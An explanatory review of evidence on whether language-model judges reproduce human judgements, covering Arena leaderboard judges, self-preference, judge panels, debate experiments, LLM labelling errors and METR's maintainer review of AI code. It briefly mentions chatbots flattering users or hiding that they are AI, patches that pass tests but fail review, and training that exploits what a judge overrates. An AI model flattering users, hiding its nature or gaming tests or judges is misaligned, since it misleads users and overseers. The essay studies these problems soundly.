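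Collecting more verdicts would not have fixed the weaker judges' errors. Han and Kim resampled the battles to find how many verdicts each judge needed to pick the voters' winner at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts in 22 of the 23 pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more in eight pairs. These two judges were less noisy than individual voters. But Sonnet fell short of the 95% standard in six pairs, Opus in eight and Luna in sixteen, even with the largest samples available (up to 100 verdicts). In those pairs the judge either favoured the other system or was too close to a tie to meet the standard.

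### When two judges agree

Developers without human votes often check a judge's conclusion by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this practice with the three cheapest judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Judges that agree | Pairs with a shared significant winner (of 23) | Shared winners that matched the voters' |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
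| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

Requiring judges to agree raised average precision from 0.80 to 0.90, but the whole improvement came from removing Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same mistake, so requiring them to agree did not improve precision. Requiring agreement with Luna left a conclusion for only 35% of the pairs.

Agreement between two judges can therefore screen out a bad judge, but it does not prove that their conclusion is correct. Han and Kim note that when two judges agree on one comparison, a developer cannot tell whether both are sound or one of them is Luna. Many comparisons would provide a clue, since Haiku and Luna agreed on a winner in few of them. Even then, the developer would know only that one of the judges was faulty, and would need human votes to find out which.

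Han and Kim ran Luna with reasoning turned off, so they cannot say whether the model or the setting caused its poor result. The setting alone does not seem to fully explain the result, because Haiku also ran without reasoning and was one of the two best judges. Without Luna, the median tau would have been 0.778, still just below the registered threshold.

Han and Kim also departed from their registered plan, which included a sixth judge, an open-weight model. They dropped it after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges. Their stated reason is that using it would have required another hosting account. Still, the finding about agreement is based on three judges, one of them very poor, and a fourth could have changed it.

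### Provider preference

Judges might rank systems poorly because they make many random mistakes or because they systematically favour some systems. To find out, Han and Kim simulated judges with the same rates of ties and disagreement as the real ones, but placed the disagreements at random. All five real taus fell within the range containing 95% of the simulated taus. With only nine systems, tau could not distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

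Grouping the systems by provider was more informative. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each judge scored a provider's systems than voters did, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The last column is the figure for the judge's own provider minus the average for other providers.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own provider minus others (95% interval) |
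|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 | +17.3 (14.1 to 21.1) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 | +12.9 (9.8 to 16.3) |
| Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −13.6 (−16.7 to −10.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 | −3.9 (−8.2 to 0.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 | +19.3 (16.1 to 22.4) |

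Flash-Lite has the largest apparent preference for its own provider, yet it ranked the systems as well as any judge. The voters' ranking may explain this, as it has four models from Google and OpenAI at the top, followed by Alibaba's, Mistral's and then three from Anthropic. Flash-Lite's and Haiku's differences from the voters follow nearly the same order, so both judges mostly widened gaps that voters had already found. Much of Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google could be the kind of exaggeration that Gera and colleagues removed before measuring bias, and so could much of Haiku's tendency to score Anthropic low.

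Exaggeration cannot explain why Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's systems, since voters had ranked those systems last. Both judges ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. But Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's systems far more strongly than Opus or Sonnet did. Opus and Sonnet may therefore be rewarding some quality that Luna also rewards and Arena voters do not, rather than favouring responses because they come from related models.

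Other researchers have looked for self-preference, where a judge favours its own responses. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own text from other writers' text. When they fine-tuned models, self-preference rose in proportion to the models' ability to recognise their own text. Gera and colleagues found some cases of self-preference, but no consistent effect across their judge set-ups.

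In September 2026, Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which reports that judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those responses. Twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026, and most also favoured responses from sibling models, according to Han and Kim.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge's ordinary mistakes can look like self-preference. A model that answers a question wrongly may also fail to recognise the right answer when judging. It may then choose a wrong response whoever wrote it, and the choice appears biased if that response is its own. They estimate that accounting for this could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%. A fair test would therefore check how often the judge also chooses another model's wrong answer to the same question.

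A judge's preference for one provider, whatever its cause, matters most when a developer compares models from different providers. If the preference raises the scores of all that provider's models by the same amount, it doesn't change the differences between them.

### Panels of judges

Developers sometimes average the verdicts of several judges in the hope that their individual biases will cancel. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges on about 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. For k judges, the equivalent number of independent votes is

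k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

With nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. More judges with equally correlated errors could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that every judge makes. Some of the 51 items may have wrong reference labels, but the errors also had a pattern, with about half involving judges wrongly finding a contradiction.

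A panel can do worse than its best member. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of five judges had a tau of 0.778, compared with 0.889 for Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. The panel protects a developer who might otherwise have chosen Luna, but a developer who knew that Haiku was a good judge would do better using Haiku alone. A developer could learn this from a small set of human votes.

Panels of language-model judges may be least reliable on tasks that depend heavily on taste. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared language-model judges with human panels on marketing ideas and found rank correlations that were typically no higher than 0.35. Changing the judge often reordered the models. The paper advises against using these judges to select or rank models. For anyone who still uses them, it recommends combining judges from several vendors, reporting how much they differ and regularly checking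 them against human ratings. Kohli's results suggest that the human checks would help more than additional judges.

### Judge error or a different standard

A judge whose rankings differ from those of voters is not necessarily wrong. The vote may poorly reflect what most people prefer, or the judge and the voters may apply different criteria.

Han and Kim report that when all twelve judges in Arena's analysis were unanimous, their choice matched the voter's in 60.6% of cases. Each battle has only one vote, and without several votes on the same battle, nobody can tell how far the judges fell short of the best possible agreement. If 60% of users would prefer response A in every battle and 40% would prefer B, judges that always chose A would agree with the majority every time but match the single vote only 60% of the time.

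Shared disagreement with voters is ambiguous for the same reason. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each chose a winner in 2,351 of Han and Kim's battles, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements had been independent, that figure would have been only 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but good judges would also all disagree with an unusual vote. Noise in the votes probably explains a substantial part of the shared disagreement, because when Han and Kim averaged the votes for each of the 23 pairs, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion.

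Noise can affect the top of the human leaderboard as well. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model came first. In both of those votes, the leading model had lost to a much lower-ranked one. With automated judges in place of voters, removing nine of 49,938 verdicts changed the top model. The two models that swapped places in the human ranking were both versions of GPT-4 and must have been almost tied, so a judge that put the other version first would hardly have made an error. For the same reason, the result is little evidence about the rest of the leaderboard.

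Human ratings also vary in controlled studies. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a study in which 20 graduate students compared answers to 50 questions, with different students seeing each pair in opposite orders. The paper concludes that human annotation is a precarious gold standard. The design mixes the effect of order with ordinary differences between people, so it measures how interchangeable annotators are, not how consistent each one is.

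More votes would reduce noise but would not show whether the judges' standard or the voters' is right. Sonnet and Opus agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but Han and Kim did not test this explanation. In July 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as human preference, which implies that votes alone do not capture everything its users need.

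Evaluators could separate these explanations by collecting perhaps twenty votes on each battle where judges and the original voter disagree. If most new voters agree with the judges, the original vote was unusual. If most disagree, the difference between judges and voters is real, and experts could check the facts in both responses. A judge that scores a plain, correct answer above an attractive, false one fails to replicate the human trend, but it may be the better judge for a medical product. The votes are the right reference for a product whose success depends on what users like.

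### Model rankings in a safety benchmark

Safety researchers also check their rankings by changing the judge, often on questions where a popular vote would be a poor reference. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, measures whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment through behaviour such as flattery, which many users may like, or failing to disclose that they are AI. Claude Opus 4.6 checked 26 models' responses to 969 opening messages for violations of specific rules.

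Huang and colleagues then replaced Opus with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The new rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.96 with the original one. This agreement with judges from other companies reduces the concern that Opus favored Anthropic's models, which were among those tested. Huang and colleagues also report that a check against human judgements supported the reliability of the Opus judge.

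However, the models' violation rates differed widely. Opus found violations in 13.8% of checks for the best model, Grok 4.7, and 67.3% for the worst, Grok 3, so any reasonable judge should reproduce the broad order. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.96 still allows a typical model to move about two places in the ranking, so it offers little support for small differences, such as the fall from 30.8% to 28.6% among the Claude Opus models released between February and September 2026.

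Replacing the final judge also fails to remove Opus's earlier influence on the benchmark. To build the benchmark, Huang and colleagues generated responses from three older models and had Opus look for violations. A rule became a check for a message only if Opus found that at least one of those models had broken it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini therefore judged responses using checks that Opus had helped select. If Opus consistently misses one kind of violation, the benchmark will contain too few checks for it, whichever model does the final judging.

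The violation rates themselves need separate evidence from human labels, because a judge that found half as many violations for every model would produce the same ranking.

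## Evidence from experiments scored by both people and models

In an experiment, the trend is a treatment effect, which is the average score with some change minus the average score without it. A judge can get the sign of this effect right but its size badly wrong, as the judge that scored decompiled code may have done.

### Right sign, wrong size

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a study of 10,000 patients, half of whom took a new antibiotic. An annotator read each patient's notes and marked whether they mentioned a side effect. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0 in log-odds, the unit of logistic regression.

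| Simulated annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

All three annotators correctly find that the drug raises the risk. The first underestimates the effect because random errors shrink the gap between the groups. The other two make fewer than half as many errors, but their estimates are further from the truth because their errors differ between the groups. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites a proof that regression estimates stay wrong when annotation errors correlate with the variables under study, no matter how small the average error is.

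Yang and Wang also rescored a real trial of a reading programme, which involved 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils at 30 American schools. Trained raters had scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and their scores showed an effect size of 0.44 on social studies writing. Eight language models graded the same essays with the same rubric. Each model's scores also showed a significant improvement, but with smaller effect sizes, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35.

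Effect sizes like these usually divide the gain by the standard deviation of the scores. Noise in a judge's scores increases the standard deviation without changing the average gain, so it could explain why all eight estimates were low. It does not easily explain their order, because GPT-oss-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores, 0.73, but Gemma-3-27B's scores gave the largest effect with a correlation of 0.65. Some of the models may have marked the programme's pupils more harshly than the other pupils, as Yang and Wang suggest. A school district would learn from any of the eight estimates that the programme works, but not whether it is worth the cost.

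### Debate and consultancy in 2024

In some experiments, the judge stands in for a human participant, and the outcome is how often it reaches the right answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) is an early example from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong one.

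The experiment compared two ways of informing the judge. In debate, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, both with access to the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The models could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine.

| Help given to the judge | Human accuracy | Model accuracy | Difference |
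|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | −12 |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% | −24 |
| Debate | 88% | 76% | −12 |

The model judges were less accurate than people throughout, but both groups did best with debate and worst with no help. Debate improved accuracy over no help by 28 points in both groups. But it improved accuracy over consultancy by 10 points for people and 22 for models, because consultancy helped the models much less than it helped people.

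These sizes are rough because the test used only 47 questions. With 400 questions, model judges still did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

Khan and colleagues also let judges question the debaters between rounds. This did not change the accuracy of human judges but lowered that of model judges. The two tests differed slightly, because a person asked the questions in one and GPT-4-Turbo asked them in the other, about a larger set of stories. Still, a researcher with only model judges would have concluded that questioning makes judges less accurate.

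Human and model judges also differed in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People were underconfident in debates, where they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, especially in consultancy. This difference matters if a developer keeps only the confident verdicts. For debates without questioning, Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, which left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Doing the same with GPT-4-Turbo would be less safe because its confident verdicts were less reliable. Even so, debate beat consultancy for both kinds of judge at every confidence cutoff the researchers tried.

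### Debate about COVID-19 claims

A later study tested debate on claims people already had strong opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o.

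People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate also did better than consultancy with every kind of model judge. Its advantage with Qwen2.5-7B was 19.0 points, so the effect with a model judge was again in the same direction as with people, and about twice as large.

GPT-4o's accuracy after debates was 69.8%, almost the same as people's, but it often disagreed with them about which claims were true. Its verdict matched the human one in 67.9% of debate sessions. Rahman and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree in 58% of sessions by chance, which is a stricter baseline.

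The researchers also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' demographics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters knew the persona, GPT-4o's accuracy after debates rose to 78.5%, which made it a poorer guide to how accurate people would be. Its agreement with the human participants did not rise, and was 66.1%.

People were underconfident when judging debates about stories but overconfident when judging COVID-19 claims, particularly when they were more than 80% sure. An automated judge that matches human confidence on one topic may therefore fail to match it on another, even if its own pattern of confidence stays the same.

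Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with claims about climate change, but only with model judges. Their results can show whether debate helps models on a second topic, but not whether the models still respond as people do.

### Judging whether an argument changes someone's mind

Both debate studies used questions with a correct answer, so people and models could respond alike simply because both were judging what was true. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested models on whether an argument will persuade a particular person, a question with no such answer. Its data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it.

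The experiment used 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that the original poster had credited with changing their view and one that the poster had not. Eight models, playing the part of the poster, read the replies one at a time and decided whether each had changed the poster's view. Their agreement with the posters' own decisions, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of replies, compared with 50% expected by chance.

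Chen and colleagues also examined which features of a reply were associated with persuasion. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to persuade.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Few words in common with the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive wording | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
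| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

The models matched people on length, the strongest cue, and on links. But people were more likely to accept replies that brought in new material, while the models' judgments favored replies that stayed close to the original post. A researcher who used these models to test whether fresh arguments persuade better would probably get the direction of the effect wrong. The models' judgments also didn't reflect the small advantage of assertive wording.

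The models also failed to match people's response to emotional appeals. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of the models on average. This evidence is weaker because only about 60 replies, or 1% of the data, were of this kind. Arguments that combined emotion with personal experience or expertise were somewhat more persuasive to the models than to people.

Part of the low agreement comes from the human data, since only one person decides whether each reply succeeded. Some posters may also have changed their minds later in the conversation, which the labels do not record. This noise would weaken the link between novelty and persuasion but would not easily reverse it. The figures are only associations, because nobody rewrote the same reply to make it more or less novel. Another quality of those replies may explain the results.

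The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models accepted replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's error rates imply that it accepted about 80% of replies when it played the poster and about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. Its total error hardly changed. Across the eight models, the ranking of persuasion strategies by effectiveness also stayed largely the same between prompts, so the models' own trends were stable even though their scores changed greatly.

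### The largest test of research conclusions

Social scientists often have people label texts, for example by political position, and then test whether the labels differ between two groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often the conclusion changes when a language model does the labelling. It ran 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

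They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with reference labels, most of them human, and another with each set of model labels. A false positive is a significant difference that appears only with the model's labels, and a missed effect is one that appears only with the reference labels. A reversed sign means both regressions found significant differences in opposite directions.

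| Labels | False positives, where the reference shows no effect | Missed effects | Reversed signs | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | not applicable |

The percentages for missed effects and reversed signs are shares of the differences found with the reference labels. Larger models missed fewer effects and reversed fewer signs, but the largest Llama produced as many false positives as the smallest. Baumann and colleagues combine the three kinds of error into an overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Newer models may do better, since these date from 2025 or earlier, but the gains from size were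 already slowing. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only 5 percentage points.

The size of an effect was even less reliable than its sign. The last column covers only effects whose sign the model got right, and GPT-4o's estimates of their size were still off by 40.5% on average. Only 2.7% of those estimates came within 10% of the reference value.

The risk was lower for larger effects and highest near the threshold of significance, where the false-positive rate approached 70% for reference p-values close to 0.05. Errors remained common further from the threshold, so a very low p-value from a model's labels does not guarantee a real effect. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some model set-ups on political ideology and the framing of issues.

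High labelling accuracy offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a set-up with an F1 score of 93% led to wrong conclusions half the time. Agreement among human annotators also did not predict which tasks a model could safely label.

The headline rates should be read cautiously because a tiny change in the labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04, which the study would count as a false positive even though the two estimates are nearly the same. A second team of human annotators would also reverse some borderline conclusions. Nobody can say how much of the 31% is due to using a model without running the same test on a second set of human labels. Analyses using the reference labels may also have missed real effects. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for it. The significance threshold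 is a less plausible explanation for the errors in effect size.

Most earlier work is more optimistic. Of 93 papers that Baumann and colleagues reviewed, 85 recommended language models for labelling, at least under some conditions. But 48 of those 85 ignored validation, and only a few of the papers mentioned the risk to later statistical conclusions.

Trying several judges and reporting only one makes the problem much worse. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect in the reference data, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the sign. Each task had 90 or more combinations. An honest researcher would rarely try them all, but a dishonest one could often find the result they wanted by searching through them.

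### From one treatment to the next

Yang and Wang's second case shows that a model's success in one study does not guarantee success in another. Gemma-3-27B had come closest of the eight models to the human result in the reading trial. The eight models also labelled economic news from Russian state television, where human coders had found that broadcasters linked officials to good news more often than to bad. Labels from Gemma and one other model gave the opposite result. People and models often disagreed about individual news items, so the human labels may also be wrong. Still, anyone who had chosen Gemma for its performance on the essays would have reversed the published finding.

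A simple model explains why success does not carry over. Suppose that a treatment changes several qualities of an answer, such as its accuracy, length and novelty, and that each quality adds a fixed amount per unit to the score. Then

judge's effect − human effect = sum over qualities of (judge's weight − human weight) × change in that quality

If a treatment doesn't change the length of answers, a judge that overrates length can still replicate the human effect perfectly, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the judge has that bias. Two biases can also cancel each other. A judge that overrates length and underrates novelty might get the right result for a treatment that increases both, but the wrong result for one that only makes answers longer.

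Khan and colleagues knew that GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments, so they limited every transcript to 900 words. The limit made their comparison of debate and consultancy fairer, but because of it, the result does not support using the same judge to compare short debates with long ones. A change of topic can cause a similar problem, because people may weigh qualities differently in a news report than in a child's essay.

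The risk is especially high when the treatment is training on the judge's own feedback, because this training rewards whatever the judge overrates. For any treatment that changes style, length or topic in a new way, the direct check is to have people score a sample of outputs from both the treated and untreated groups. These scores can also help correct the estimate, as *More power to you* (Mozer and Miratrix, 2023) does for randomised trials with written outcomes.

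## Evidence from progress over time in AI-written code

Coding benchmarks usually use test suites as automated judges, and many people treat rising benchmark scores as a measure of how fast AI is improving. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared one set of scores with the decisions of people who approve code for real projects.

The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems (called issues) from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the patch succeeds if the code then passes the benchmark's tests. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), where they review proposed changes. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. Four Claude models and GPT-5, all released between mid-2024 and September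 2025, wrote the patches.

METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The models had only one attempt at each issue, while human developers can usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore does not interpret the results as a limit on what the models can do.

Maintainers also reject some good code. To measure this, METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted, and they accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a normalised score of 50%. This applies the earlier formula for pass/fail judges, treating the maintainers as a judge with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1. If the maintainers sometimes accept bad patches, the normalised scores are too high.

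### A clear gap in level and an uncertain gap in growth

After normalisation, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 points higher than their acceptance rates (standard error 2.7). Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates (standard error 5.5, 95% confidence interval about −1 to 20). METR calls the faster rise only weak evidence that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard.

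The difference in growth also depends a lot on which data are used. A positive number in the table means test scores rose faster than acceptance rates.

| Data | Difference in yearly gain (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, normalised | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, not normalised | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Record-setting models only | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
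| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The record-setting models are the same five without GPT-5. Removing it cuts the estimated difference by more than half, because GPT-5 was released late and did well on the tests but wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models.

In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores, while in Sphinx and pytest, test scores rose faster. The estimates for scikit-learn and Sphinx are 33.5 points apart, or about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But only one or two people reviewed each project's patches, so the difference could come from their personal standards as easily as from the projects' tests.

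The evidence for the gap in level is much stronger. The gap was at least 18 points in every project. METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 patches and could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Across that range, the average gap would still be about 16 to 29 points.

### Why the human trend partly copies the test trend

METR's main analysis counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. This makes a model's acceptance rate, before normalisation, the product of two numbers:

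acceptance rate = test pass rate × share of passing patches that maintainers accept

Suppose the maintainers had tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each passing patch. If the pass rate rose from 40% to 60%, the acceptance rate would rise from about 20% to 30%, and the two trends would appear to agree even though nobody had looked at the code. The acceptance rate is the pass rate multiplied by the share of passing patches that maintainers accept, and only that share reflects human judgement.

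METR reports that maintainers accepted AI patches that passed the tests less often than human ones. LeadDev reports that they rejected between half and two-thirds of these AI patches, depending on the model. METR's normalised and raw results together imply that the average test pass rate was about 58% and the average acceptance rate about 23%, so maintainers accepted roughly 39% of passing patches. That share seems to have changed little with the models' release dates.

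Test results and maintainer acceptance did not always improve together. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its acceptance rate was hardly better. Many of its additional passing patches solved the issue with code that the maintainers considered poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

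METR also checked whether maintainers would reject the patches that failed. The check covered 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. Correcting for this error rate hardly changed METR's results. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and not random. One case in 27 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 19%.

Tests do sometimes reject good code. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified problem whose tests require a particular function name, so many valid solutions fail. If such errors were common in METR's sample, they would have lowered the older models' acceptance rates most, because those models failed the tests more often. The true human trend would then be flatter than METR's estimate. Before normalisation, acceptance rose by about 12.5 points a year. That annual rise would be about 1 point smaller if maintainers would accept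 3.7% of failed patches, and about 5 points smaller if they would accept 19%. Such errors therefore cannot explain why test scores rose faster.

### Slopes, proportions and time horizons

Whether two trends match also depends on the scale. If maintainers always accept half of the passing patches, a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 60% becomes a rise in acceptance from 20% to 30%. The tests replicate the direction of the human trend and its proportional growth of 50%, but not its slope, because the pass rate gains 20 percentage points while acceptance gains only 10.

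The proportional match disappears if an evaluator counts failures instead of successes. In the same example, test failures fall from 60% to 40%, a drop of one third, while rejections fall from 80% to 70%, a drop of one eighth.

METR's results resemble this example. Before normalisation, the test pass rate averaged 58% and rose by about 28 points a year, while acceptance averaged 23% and rose by 12.5 points a year. Relative to those averages, the yearly gains are 48% and 55%, so there is no sign that acceptance grew proportionally more slowly. Normalisation divides acceptance by 0.68, which makes its line steeper and reduces the difference in slope from 15.5 to 9.6 points a year, but leaves its proportional growth unchanged.

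The right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how many more usable patches a new model will write needs the gain in points, which the tests would overstate. A forecaster who wants to know when maintainers will accept 80% of patches can't find out by extending the test trend and dividing by two. If maintainers keep accepting half of passing patches, acceptance will stop at 50% when the pass rate reaches 100%. Further progress would have to come from better code in the passing patches, which a benchmark can't measure once every patch passes.

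METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

| Model | Issues passed, out of 95 | Time horizon, tests | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
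| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Each model has a longer horizon than the one before it when the tests decide which solutions pass. GPT-5 is level with the oldest model when the maintainers decide, and three of the ten pairs of models are in the opposite order. These horizons are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range. METR considers the gap between the two sets of horizons robust but draws no conclusion about which set grows faster. Its 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months.

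According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argues that such gaps may not last long, because models quickly close even a tenfold gap if AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, the roughly sevenfold gap for Sonnet 4.5 would take about 8 to 17 months to close. This holds only if the horizon based on maintainers' judgments doubles as fast as general capabilities do, and METR's data are too noisy to show whether it does.

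### Did acceptance rates stop rising?

METR fitted a straight line to the acceptance rates. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that they look more like a single step up in late 2024 followed by a plateau. The post compares METR's sloped line, the step, and a flat line by leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model at a time, fits each shape to the other four, and measures the squared error in predicting the missing model's rate.

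| Description of the acceptance rates | Average squared error | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight upward line | 0.0129 | 11.4 |
| One step up, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 |

Five models are too few to support Entropic Thoughts' conclusion that language models have not become better at programming for over a year. The typical errors of the three descriptions (steady growth, a step and a flat line) differ by at most 1.4 points, while each model's normalised acceptance rate has a standard error of about 6 points from chance alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before the supposed step, so when the procedure removes it, no data remain for estimating the lower level. The flat line also had a smaller error than the step, so anyone who uses these errors to reject steady growth should reject the step as well.

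The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage when the data are this sparse. To predict Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate, it fits a line to four models released within seven months of one another and extends it back eight months. Small errors in those four rates can change the line's slope a lot. With these release dates and 6 points of random scatter, a flat line would on average predict better than a sloping one even if the true acceptance rate was rising by 11 points a year.

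METR's figures are consistent with some improvement over the whole period. They imply a normalised rise of about 18 points a year, though much of that comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low acceptance rate. Among the four 2025 models, the slope has a standard error of roughly 14 points a year, which is too large to distinguish no improvement from a rise of 20 points a year. The apparent plateau also covers only seven months of releases, from February to September 2025. Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for later models.

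A newer benchmark covers some of those models, but it can't extend METR's series because its tasks are harder and no maintainer reviews the models' patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks for which open-source maintainers wrote down what they would require before accepting a patch. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set. Tests and a language model check the patches against the written requirements, so FrontierCode is itself an automated judge whose agreement with maintainers needs testing. It also comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent.

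### When a new version replaces the judge

A comparison over time becomes less reliable if the judge changes between measurements. If an old judge scored system A and a new one scored its successor, B, then

measured change = human change + [new judge's offset for B − old judge's offset for A]

Suppose people rate A and B equally, but the old judge always scores 5 points too high and the new judge always scores 5 points too low. If the old judge scores A and the new judge scores B, the scores will fall by 10 points even though neither judge has a differential bias. Sunkavalli's essay scores fell in this way when a newer Claude Sonnet model replaced the previous judge.

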